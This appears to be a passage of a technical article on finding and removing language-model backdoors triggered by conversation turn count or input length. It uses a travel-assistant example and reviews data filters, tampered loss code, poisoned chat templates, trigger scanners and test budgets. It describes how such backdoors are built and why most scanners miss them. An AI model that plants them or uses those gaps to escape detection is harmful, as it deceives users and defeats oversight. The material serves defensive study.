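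This is strong evidence of an association, but it could have an innocent cause. Long dialogues contain more replies and so more chances for a tool call, which is why the full table should have one row per reply. Customers with complicated bookings may also write more and need more tools, so the company should repeat the comparison within each topic. It can also add a column for the contributor, since topic would be unlikely to explain why two accounts supplied all 90 dialogues, if they did. Somebody still has to read the dialogues, but the table narrows them to a manageable 90.

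The checker must also measure dialogue length as the number of tokens the model reads before it writes the reply, counted with that model's own tokenizer and chat template. A payload that copies the conversation into an email makes the dialogue longer, so total length would be associated with the payload even if length had not triggered it.

Wen and colleagues say that statistical analysis of the data is largely ineffective because there are few poisoned samples, but they did not test any such analysis. The worked example suggests that their claim is too pessimistic when the payload is conspicuous and rare in normal data. The claim is more plausible when the checker does not know what the payload is.

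A checker who suspects tool calls needs only one test, but a checker with no specific suspicion might test 200 features of the replies against 20 turn and length thresholds, which makes 4,000 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about 200 of them would be false positives in a clean corpus. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which raises the required chi-squared value from 3.84 to about 19. The tool-call result, at 803, would still be significant.

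Less conspicuous payloads might not. Suppose that the payload is an unhelpfully short answer, that a fifth of ordinary dialogues already contain one, and that the corpus has grown to 30,000 dialogues, of which 3,000 are long. If 90 of the long ones are poisoned, short answers appear in 22.4% of long dialogues and 20% of the others. The chi-squared value is 9.6, which would look significant in a single test but fails the corrected standard. (With so many clean long examples, the model might not learn the backdoor at all. Wen and colleagues added only up to 100.)

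A checker can reduce the number of tests by searching one half of the corpus and using the other half only to confirm what turns up. Another option is to replace most of the reply columns with a score for how improbable each stored reply is under a reference model, which does not require guessing the payload. The checker can then average this score by turn and length. An advert that starts at turn nine should raise the average from that turn onward. A fluent payload would raise it less, and replies deep in a conversation may be harder or easier to predict anyway, so the checker would need a trusted corpus for comparison.

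The search should continue after one association is found, because the model may have other triggers. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained three different word triggers into the same model. Each trigger's success rate was within two percentage points of its rate when trained alone. If structural triggers behave similarly, a company that removes the 90 tool calls should run the whole table again.

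### Filters that use activations or gradients

Other filters examine how a model processes each training example. CUBE groups examples by the model's internal activations. GraCeFul, introduced in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), groups them by their gradients. An example's gradient is the change to the model's weights that training on that example alone would call for. GraCeFul splits the examples into two groups and discards the smaller one, assuming that an attacker poisons only a small part of the data. As described, the method would also discard part of a clean dataset.

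Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, give each example its own score instead. They take the gradient G at the model's output layer, which is a sum over the tokens of the example:

G = Σ_t (p_t − y_t) h_tᵀ

Here p_t is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token, y_t marks the token that actually comes next, and h_t is the model's internal state at that point. The filter breaks G into its 16 strongest directions, with strengths σ_1 to σ_16, and measures how evenly the total is spread among them:

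H = −(Σ_j q_j log q_j) / log 16, where q_j = σ_j / (σ_1 + … + σ_16)

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples scored higher. The researchers argue that this is because a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also teach a link between trigger and payload. The filter places its cut-off in the gap between the low and high scores.

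They compared the three filters on four question-answering datasets and four attacks, using Llama-2-7B and data that was 10% poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of removed examples that were poisoned.

| Filter | What it uses | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Groups of activations | 98–100% | 31–71% |
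| GraCeFul | Groups of gradients | 89–100% | 94–100% |
| GradSentry | Spread of each gradient | 100% | 70–99.9% |

On the test that matters most, all three did well: a model trained on the filtered data almost never produced the payload. They differed in how much clean data they removed. CUBE's lowest F1 corresponds to a precision of about 19%, so roughly four in five of the examples it removed were clean. GradSentry's low scores all came from one dataset, where over 40% of what it removed was clean. Its advantage was clearest when more than half the data was poisoned. Its average F1 was then about 99%, while the two grouping methods fell to 50% or less.

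The triggers in the four attacks were rare words, a fixed sentence, several words in different parts of the input, and a biblical writing style, none of which is structural. The payload was always the same sentence with a link.

The method may also work for turn and length triggers, because the payload enters the formula directly through y_t, while the trigger matters only through the model's internal state. A fixed advert to which the model assigns low probability should therefore produce an unusual gradient whether a word or a turn number triggers it. But a nine-turn dialogue may contain one poisoned reply and eight normal ones, and summing over all its tokens could dilute the signal. Scoring each reply separately would avoid that. Longer examples also add more terms to the sum and may score higher for that reason alone. A filter that removed long dialogues indiscriminately would discard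 the clean ones that help to counteract a length trigger. The GradSentry experiments do not settle these questions, but an experiment with turn and length triggers could.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts with a prompt that has already produced the payload and looks for the training examples responsible. With 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned with a word trigger, its method identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision, while older gradient-based methods did poorly. The method is useful for investigating an incident, but before deployment, a checker who has not yet reached the triggering turn, say the ninth, has no bad reply to trace.

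### The training code

All these methods can only find poison that is in the stored data. In the turn-triggered attack by Lu and colleagues, the stored data is clean, so a data filter would correctly pass it. The compromised loss code adds the poison during training. It runs on every batch of training examples and works out the turn of each reply. For turns one to eight, it uses the stored reply as the text to be learned, and from turn nine it uses the attacker's text instead.

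Lu and colleagues build on *Blind Backdoors*, a 2021 attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that predates chat assistants and also tampered with the loss. The tampered code may come from a software supplier, so reviewing only code the company wrote would not be enough.

A reviewer knows roughly what a legitimate loss function needs to do. In ordinary fine-tuning, it takes the model's predictions and the tokens of the stored replies, and averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. It must identify the assistant's tokens, because developers often train only on those. It rarely needs to count turns, and even more rarely needs to create text. Some legitimate projects give more weight to later turns, so a turn counter needs an explanation but doesn't prove an attack.

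The training run must also use the code that was reviewed. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The company can record the hashes of the reviewed code and its imported libraries, then calculate them again on the training machine as the run begins. Matching hashes show that nobody replaced the files in between, but the reviewer may still have missed something.

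A more direct check is to test what the loss function does. The company saves some training batches, along with the target tokens and the loss that the code reported for them. It then compares the targets with the stored dialogues and recalculates the loss with a few lines of independent code. The saved batches must include the longest dialogues, because a backdoor triggered at turn nine would not replace any replies in a batch where no conversation gets that far.

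If the budget allows, the company can also train a second model from the same starting point and on the same data, using an unmodified standard trainer. The two models' weights will differ a little even without an attack, because large training runs are seldom exactly repeatable, so it is more useful to compare how well each model predicts clean replies that neither was trained on, turn by turn. If the first model was trained to replace its answers from turn nine, its predictions of a reply's opening words should suddenly get worse at that turn, while the second model's should not. If the payload comes at the end of an otherwise normal answer, the difference would appear where the reply ought to stop.

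If both models show the same jump at turn nine, the loss code is probably not the cause, and the company should recheck the data and the starting model. A backdoor in the starting model can survive fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues took a model they had trained to reveal its system prompt in long inputs and fine-tuned it again on clean news articles. It still revealed the prompt in about 40% of triggered cases. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that started without the backdoor, so an ordinary performance test would not have exposed the backdoor.

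### The chat template

A poisoned chat template can produce the same symptoms without any training. The template runs on the full list of messages before every reply, so it can add hidden instructions to the model's input when the messages meet a certain condition. The weights are untouched, so this is not strictly a backdoor in the model, but a customer would see no difference. Someone who examined only the weights would find nothing.

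Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested chat-template backdoors on 18 models. In their scenario, an attacker downloads a model in the GGUF format, which stores the weights and template in one file, then edits the template and publishes the modified model under a new listing. The edit took fewer than ten lines. When the latest user message contained a chosen phrase, the template added an instruction at the top of the system prompt. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and did not measurably change when it was absent.

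The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and removed them afterwards. The site's scanners raised no warning. They check for malware, unsafe file formats and known software vulnerabilities, and a template is just text containing ordinary programming logic. Neither Hugging Face nor the developer of LM Studio, an application for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

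In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that Hugging Face's checks missed their poisoned templates. They then prompted GPT-4o to check each template for malicious instructions. It flagged them 7.5% of the time, on average, across 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack. That is a poor result, since the templates contained a plain sentence telling the model to give a certain answer whenever a certain word appeared. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

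Comparing the template with the provider's original, line by line, takes little effort and is more dependable. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool for this, but they warn that it would raise too many false alarms across a whole platform, because many companies alter their templates for good reasons, such as adding a standing system prompt. This is less of a problem for a company checking its own model, which can approve its altered template once, record the hash, and check every later copy against it. Fogel and colleagues say the open-model ecosystem lacks an equivalent of SLSA, a standard that lets software users verify where a file came from and how it was built.

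Without a trusted original, a checker has to look for suspicious logic. Fogel and colleagues suggest flagging any template that goes through the messages, tests a user's message for a particular string, and then adds text to the system prompt. This rule would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation, though they wrote it knowing what those files contained. They acknowledge that an attacker could disguise the code.

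Both studies used words or sentences as triggers, and a rule that looks for tests on words would miss a structural trigger. A template can count messages as easily as it can search them, so a checker should examine every condition that depends on the number, order or length of messages. Some will be harmless, such as a test for whether the first message is a system prompt. Harmless conditions normally affect only the markers around messages, whereas a condition that adds instructions after the eighth exchange has no obvious innocent purpose.

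The checker can also run the template without running the model. Templates normally produce the same output for the same input, so the checker can feed in placeholder conversations of every length from one to fifty turns, then remove the placeholders from the results. Only the expected speaker marks and any approved system prompt should remain, and each additional turn should add the same marks as the one before. This takes seconds and would expose, for example, an instruction that appears at turn nine. It would miss an instruction that appears only from turn sixty or only when the conversation also contains a secret word, so it cannot replace reading the code.

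These checks must cover the template that the deployed assistant loads. A company may fine-tune with one copy and then convert the model to GGUF, a format that stores its own copy of the template in the file. By April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. With so few, reviewers could plausibly examine every template in circulation and publish a list of approved hashes.

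## What trigger scanners and standard backdoor defences find

The checker can still examine the finished model if the travel company's data, code and template all look clean, or if the checker works for a business that rents the assistant and has never seen them. Researchers designed most of the tools for this with word triggers in mind, and these tools mostly leave turn and length backdoors working. One tool reacts strongly to a length trigger, but by accident.

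### Filters on the user's message

ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, looks for words that do not belong. It uses a small language model, usually GPT-2, to calculate a message's perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is. It then leaves out each word in turn and recalculates. If p_0 is the perplexity of the whole message and p_i is the perplexity without word i, the suspicion score of that word is:

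f_i = p_0 − p_i

ONION scores each word by how much more surprising it makes the sentence, then deletes every word whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. A meaningless letter string in an ordinary sentence gets a high score.

A length trigger contains no out-of-place word for ONION to delete. Wen and colleagues ran ONION on inputs that averaged 100 tokens and had set off the payload every time. The mildest setting deleted between one and two tokens per input and left the attack success rate at 98.9%. The harshest deleted about ten and left it at 90.5%. The rate fell only because the deletions shortened some inputs to below the trigger's length threshold. Deleting a tenth of every message would also spoil many ordinary requests.

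Back-translation translates the message into another language and back, which usually removes unusual wording but keeps the meaning. Lu and colleagues tested ONION and back-translation against their turn trigger. The attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with these defences, compared with 96% to 99% without any defence.

RAP adds a specially chosen rare word to the input and measures how far the probability of a suspected target answer falls. The probability should fall for an ordinary answer but barely change for one forced by a backdoor, so RAP flags inputs where the fall is small. *The Model Plants the Trigger* tested all three filters on the backdoor that reacts to a word in the assistant's own reply. Averaged over four models and three poisoning levels, the backdoor's success rate was 96% without a defence, 95% with ONION, 94% with RAP and 91% with back-translation. These rates again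 cover only conversations in which the word appeared. The largest fall, from 96% to 74%, came from back-translation on the DeepSeek model, but the 74% seems to be based on only 39 conversations.

These filters can work well on the triggers they were made for. When Tong and colleagues split a trigger into two rare letter strings, ONION cut the attack success rate on Mistral from at least 96% to below 2%. About half of the attacks still worked when the trigger was a pair of common first names.

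### Reading the whole transcript

A filter that checks only the user's message cannot find a trigger word in the assistant's reply. Scanning the entire conversation would include that word, but the scanner would still have to recognise it as suspicious.

ONION probably would not flag "dormant". The assistant chose the word because it was likely in an answer about volcanoes, so removing it should not make the text much less surprising. A rarity filter strict enough to catch "dormant" would also flag every chat about penguins. In the three conversation collections that *The Model Plants the Trigger* examined, "penguin" appears in 0.06% to 0.10% of exchanges, which is within the range for "dormant".

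Back-translating the assistant's earlier replies is more promising, because "dormant" might come back as "inactive". Nobody has yet reported whether that disarms the backdoor.

A checker can also pool transcripts. Suppose a service has found 40 conversations in which the model complied with a harmful request, and the word "dormant" appears earlier in 30 of them (both numbers are invented). At 0.19%, the highest rate found in ordinary exchanges, 40 exchanges would contain the word less than 0.1 times on average. The association would be clear even though no single transcript looks odd. This method requires several known cases and a checker that can recognise the payload.

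Scanning more text also takes more computation. ONION runs its language model once for every word it checks. Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI) runs the suspect model instead, to measure how much each word changes that model's final internal state. Tong and colleagues found that using such methods to clean a whole training set took about six times as long as the fine-tuning. BKI also failed on their split triggers, because neither word had much effect without the other.

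For a pure turn trigger, the relevant information is the number of turns, which anyone can count in the full transcript. A scanner that only scores words doesn't use that number.

### STRIP and an accidental length test

STRIP makes several copies of an input, mixes different harmless text into each, and checks whether the model's output varies. An ordinary input should produce varied answers. If the input contains a trigger word, every copy still contains it, so the model should keep giving the attacker's answer. STRIP measures the variation as the entropy of the first token of the output:

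H = −Σ p_i log p_i

p_i is the probability of the i-th possible first token. H is zero when only one token is possible and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Wen and colleagues applied STRIP to their Gemma news classifier, whose threshold is 90 tokens. They used 50 inputs in each length range and 15 altered copies of each. The added text was about 60 tokens long, which gives the approximate lengths in the second column.

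| Original length | Length with added text | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the altered copies are around the threshold and the two models look similar. In the last row, the added text puts the copies well past the threshold, and the backdoored model gives almost the same answer every time. The clean model's entropy also falls slightly as inputs get longer, so a checker needs a reference model, or at least a separate baseline for each length.

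None of the original inputs met the trigger condition, because the longest had 70 tokens. STRIP is meant to detect poisoned inputs, so flagging these harmless articles would be an error, even though the model does contain a backdoor. A checker who saw STRIP flag almost every medium-length message might well conclude that the tool was broken and switch it off.

The signal also depends on how much text STRIP adds. With much shorter additions, the copies would have stayed below the threshold. If a backdoor activates only at an exact length or within a range of lengths, the additions may make the copies too long to activate it. Added text would not change a conversation's turn index, so STRIP should find nothing unusual at turn two of the travel assistant's chats. At turn nine, a fixed advert at the start of every reply would produce low entropy, but answers that are merely too short would not,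 because they would still begin in different ways.

A checker can get the same signal on purpose by lengthening inputs in measured steps while keeping the task the same, and looking for an abrupt change. Wen and colleagues recommend this kind of test and stress that their backdoor is not inherently undetectable.

### Searching for the payload

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it assumes that a backdoored model given a clean prompt and the first token of the payload will produce the rest of the payload, even without the trigger.

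BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the possible first token of a payload. It places the token at the start of the reply to a range of ordinary prompts and examines what the model would write next. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. The fixed payload in the turn-triggered attack by Lu and colleagues begins with "Haha". If the model continues "Haha" with the same sentence whatever the user has asked, BAIT treats that sentence as a probable payload.

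The original results were strong. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the developers of BAIT tested it on 153 models and six types of attack. It reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

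BAIT did not detect Wen and colleagues' length-triggered models. It either stopped without finding a meaningful target or returned an unrelated string. It did not flag the clean models either.

There are two likely reasons. The first is that the payload was a one-word topic label, so once BAIT had supplied its first token, the model had little or nothing left to complete. The label was also correct for about a quarter of the articles, so a tendency to produce it would not look strange. The second is that BAIT's prompts may have been too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT's central assumption is that the payload's first token can stand in for the trigger, which may be less reliable when the trigger is the length of the input. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but they could be separated by running BAIT on a backdoor with a long, fixed payload, using prompts on both sides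 of the length threshold.

BAIT, which Lu and colleagues did not include among their defences, might do better on that test because it looks for payloads like their fixed sentence. It would have less to find in a model that reveals its current system prompt, since only the introductory phrase stays the same, and nothing to find in a model that gives shortened answers.

### Reconstructing the trigger

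Other scanners try to recover the trigger itself, an approach called trigger inversion. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions of TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, became much less effective on large models. But Reese and colleagues also warn that newer triggers, including conversational context, make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

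Searching for triggers in language models is difficult because there are so many possible phrases. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. Some ordinary words also produce the suspected answer because of their meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a review classifier towards "positive". Its method excludes such words from the search.

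Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the template marks that come just before a user's message, and lets the model write the rest. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, hoping that some of the outputs will reproduce poisoned training examples.
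2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies to a further set of questions.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the questions:

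L(x) = average of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

Here x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. L_attn is low when the question's tokens attend little to the candidate, which suggests a trigger because these backdoored models process triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when the output becomes nearly certain. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply improbable. A real trigger should therefore have a low total.

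The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It does not need the exact trigger, since part of the phrase was often enough to activate the backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the same fixed-sentence models, depending on the model family, counting only families for which it finished within 24 hours.

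All of those triggers were fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a trigger as something contained in the input, and no string of ten tokens can represent "the ninth turn". The scanner's procedure also makes it likely to miss the travel advert backdoor. A memorised example would have to run through nine exchanges before the advert appeared. Even if the model leaked one, the scanner would then test candidate phrases on single short questions at turn one, where the advert never appears. Those questions would also be too short to activate a length backdoor set at several hundred tokens.

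The method may already work poorly when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. In a test of the memorisation step alone, only one of 512 free samples of 30 tokens drawn from the model was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about a Harry Potter title, which would not itself have activated the backdoor.

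Another method, *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), aims to make a poisoned model aware of its own trigger. The evaluation covers five backdoors, all with text triggers. One requires four short strings in an exact order, so it depends partly on structure, but a user still has to type the strings.

If a turn trigger has a single threshold somewhere in the first 50 turns, there are only 50 possibilities to search, and one 50-turn conversation covers them all. These scanners miss such triggers because their tests never vary the turn.

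### Removing the behaviour without finding it

A company might skip detection and treat the model as if it had a backdoor. The usual treatments are further fine-tuning on clean data, pruning (setting the weights that seem least important to zero) and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits). Lu and colleagues applied all three to models with the turn trigger, and the table gives the attack success rate afterwards. The pruning method did not support three of the models.

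| Model | No treatment | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96% | 96% | 52% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 95% | – | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 71% | – | 99% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 99% | 97% | – | 87% |

Fine-tuning barely lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it helped noticeably only on Mistral. It was more effective against the length trigger, which still worked about 40% of the time.

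The choice of clean data for fine-tuning probably matters. If none of the new conversations reaches a ninth turn, fine-tuning gives the model no example of how to behave there. Long, clean conversations in the original training data weaken a length trigger, so fine-tuning on similar conversations afterwards is a reasonable precaution, but it needs to be tested separately.

Pruning had the largest effect and also did the most damage to the model's general ability. It roughly halved the backdoor's success rate on Llama, but the model's MMLU score fell from 46% to 35%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost about half of its margin over chance.

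Quantisation lowered MMLU scores by about 0.5 to 3 percentage points and left most of the backdoor in place. In the tests of the assistant-side word, the backdoor still had an average success rate of 93% when each weight was stored in four bits. Companies often quantise models to save memory, but they should not count this as a security measure.

More specialised pruning may work even less well against structural triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) builds on the finding that a trigger word works almost anywhere in a prompt, and that quite different words can also elicit the harmful reply. A turn trigger depends on the place in the conversation rather than the words, so the neurons this method isolates for word triggers may not be the ones that matter for turn triggers.

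Tong and colleagues propose a defence that does not change the model's weights. While the model writes the opening words of a reply, the defence subtracts an intermediate layer's predictions from the final layer's, on the theory that the backdoor takes effect late in the network. This reduced the success rate of their split triggers to between 0.4% and 32%, with a slight loss of quality. The defence does not depend on the trigger being a word, so it would be worth trying on turn and length backdoors.

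*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist. Ordinary safety training is less dependable. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which such training failed to remove backdoors and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

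After any of these treatments, the company still has to find out whether the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

### What a clean scan means

A scan supports a claim only about the triggers it could have found. A clean result from the Microsoft scanner means that, at the settings used, it found no fixed phrase of up to ten tokens that substantially changes the model's replies to short, single questions. The model could still have a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends treating the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a business that only rents the assistant cannot run it.

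In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 models on a download site have a backdoor with a word trigger, 10 have one with a structural trigger (turn or length), and 970 are clean. A scanner catches 88% of the word triggers, none of the structural ones, and raises no false alarms. It flags 18 models and passes 982. About 12 of the models that pass have a backdoor, so a clean result reduces the risk of a backdoor from 3% to 1.2%. Ten of those 12 backdoors have structural triggers, so a second scanner that also misses these would barely reduce the risk further.

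A positive result can also come from a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop these "natural trojans", which behave like backdoors. The company should fix such a weakness, but it is not evidence of an attacker.

### Where searching for words still helps

Word triggers remain a threat, and methods for finding them are improving. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) prompt a text classifier to give a short explanation with each label, then measure how much of the explanation's wording comes from the input. When a trigger forces the label, the explanation tends to be poorly grounded in the input. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of clean inputs, this check beat ONION and every other detector they compared, on two models, five datasets and four kinds of attack. It was much weaker when the attacker also controlled the explanations.

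All four attacks insert text into the input. But the check tests for a mismatch between the input and the explanation, whatever the cause, so it might also catch a classifier that labels every long article "World". The check would be less useful for a chat assistant whose backdoor makes it give a short but relevant answer.

Word filters are most clearly useful against combined triggers. If a backdoor needs both the ninth turn and a secret word, deleting the word keeps it inactive. Lu and colleagues use the same rare letter string in their combined triggers as Wen and colleagues. It is also one of the two strings Tong and colleagues used in the split trigger that ONION almost completely disarmed on Mistral. ONION was less reliable on Llama, where between 7% and 71% of attacks with those strings still succeeded. It would also probably miss a secret word that fits naturally into the sentence.

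Trigger reconstruction could also help if its last two steps were changed. The Microsoft scanner might extract the secret word from memorised text and then discard it because it has no effect at turn one. A checker can instead keep the suspicious strings and try each one late in a conversation and in long inputs. Ten strings, two turn positions and two input lengths make 40 combinations, few enough to run on every model.

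## Testing a model at controlled turn counts, lengths and formats

The trigger scanners ask short, single questions, but a tester can also hold longer conversations with the model, without needing its files or knowing the payload. The tester first searches widely for abnormal replies, then changes one property of the conversation at a time to find the cause of any that appear.

### Running conversations past the expected depth

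The search uses ordinary conversations on varied subjects and continues each one well past the point where customers usually stop. If most of the travel company's chats end before turn 20, a limit of 50 turns leaves a reasonable margin. Running more short conversations cannot replace running long ones. For example, the main backdoor that Lu and colleagues built starts at the ninth turn, so a test that ends at the eighth cannot trigger it.

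A test too short to reach the trigger can still reveal the payload by chance. On conversations unlike their training data, those models produced about one stray payload in 95 untriggered turns. If stray payloads occur independently, 36 eight-turn conversations have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The DeepSeek model produced fewer, so the same chance would require about 160 conversations. A tester who sees an advert once at turn six and cannot reproduce it should therefore try later turns before dismissing it.

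The tester compares each reply with what a reference model writes after the same history, because separate conversations would soon move to different subjects and the comparison would mean little. The tester can give the reference model the suspect model's conversation before each reply, but once that conversation contains an advert, the reference model may return to the advert's subject. Putting the reference model's replies into both histories avoids this, but the suspect model then never sees its own earlier answers. It is worth running some conversations each way.

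If both models return token probabilities, the tester can score a reply y of n tokens at turn t like this:

s_t = (1/n) Σ_i [log p(y_i | D_t, y_<i) − log p_ref(y_i | D_t, y_<i)]

Here p and p_ref are the probabilities under the suspect and reference models, and D_t is the shared history. The score is near zero when both models assign the reply about the same probability. It is high for a fixed advert that is likely only under the suspect model, so a plot of the average score against the turn number should jump at turn nine. Probabilities may also reveal changes that are not visible in the text. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that small shifts in probabilities can expose the effects of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to the changed behaviour. It is unknown whether a turn trigger leaves such traces before the turn when it fires.

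A language model judge can describe how the two sets of replies differ using only their text. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that this worked about as well as a method that uses the models' internal features. The judge should be given the replies grouped by turn, because a general summary could miss a difference that appears only in late turns.

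A business that rents the assistant may have no reference model to compare it with. It can instead ask the same question early and late in a conversation and use the early answer as the baseline. This works only if the question is self-contained, such as one about breakfast, because the answer to a question like "which of those two is cheaper?" depends on the earlier turns.

### How many tests, and what they cost

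If the payload appears with probability p whenever the trigger holds, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, 59 tests give the tester just over a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. The table applies the formula to this 5% case and to rates measured by Lu and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues.

| Case | Chance of payload per test | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
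|---|---|---|
| Turn trigger, from turn nine | 98% | 1 |
| Tool call, 700 tokens or more | 78% | 2 |
| Tool call, 500 to 700 tokens | 37% | 7 |
| System prompt revealed four tokens below the threshold | 15% | 19 |
| Invented weak backdoor | 5% | 59 |
| Tool call, below 500 tokens | 1% | 299 |

The three tool-call rows describe one backdoored model. Two long conversations are as useful for detecting the backdoor as 299 short ones, so a tester with a fixed budget should usually test more conditions before adding repeats.

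If no payload appears in n independent tests, its rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, 300 tests without a payload put the rate below about 1% under the tested conditions. A service with 10,000 such conversations a day could still produce up to about 100 payloads daily. Replies from the same conversation are not independent tests, because they share a subject and a history, so it is safer to use the number of conversations tested at each turn as n.

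Two methods can estimate rare behaviour from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad output. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast rare behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It draws replies from a deliberately unsafe model, which misbehaves often, and reweights them to estimate how often the model being tested misbehaves. This took about 5% of the samples needed when sampling repeatedly from the tested model.

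Neither method replaces a search over turns, because asking a thousand times as many opening questions still tests the model only at turn one. Importance sampling also needs an unsafe model that misbehaves in the same way as the target, and a tester who doesn't know the payload would struggle to build one.

Long conversations are expensive because the model reads the whole history again before every reply. At an assumed 300 tokens per exchange, the input at turn t is about 300t tokens, and a 50-turn conversation requires

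300 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 382,500 input tokens.

Fifty-nine such conversations need about 22.6 million tokens, and 300 need about 115 million. Running a reference model as well doubles these totals. An eight-turn conversation needs only 10,800 tokens, so a tester can run 35 of them with the tokens needed for one long conversation. Lu and colleagues expect attackers to exploit this trade-off. With caching, in which the system keeps its computations for text it has already read, only about 15,000 tokens per long conversation are new.

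The tester can also supply 49 finished exchanges as a prewritten history, which most chat interfaces accept, and ask the model only for the fiftieth reply. Each test then uses about 15,000 tokens without caching, so 59 tests use 885,000. However, a backdoor may not work in conversations much longer than those used to train it. Lu and colleagues trained and tested theirs on conversations of at most 15 turns, so their results do not establish that the payload still appears at turn 50. Adding tests at turns 12 and 25 brings the total to about 1.5 million tokens, 7% of the number needed for the full conversations.

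Once a threshold payload has appeared, the tester can quickly find the turn where it starts. If turn 50 produces the payload and turn 25 does not, the tester tries a turn halfway between, and keeps halving the range. Six steps are enough to find a threshold among 50 turns, with a few repeats at each step in case the payload does not appear every time.

### Which triggers a sweep reaches

Skipping turns works for a threshold because the condition, once met, stays met. Other triggers need different coverage.

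| Trigger | Smallest set of tests that reaches it |
|---|---|
| Turn threshold | One turn beyond the threshold |
| Every second, third or fourth turn | Any four consecutive turns |
| One particular turn | Every turn up to the chosen limit |
| Length threshold | One input beyond the threshold |
| Band of lengths | Lengths spaced no wider than the band |
| Exact length | Every length, or nearly every one |

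A tester who skips turns can miss a periodic trigger. A single test at turn 50 would catch a payload that appears on every even turn but miss one that appears on every third or fourth turn. Testing turns 47 to 50 catches all three, wherever the cycle starts.

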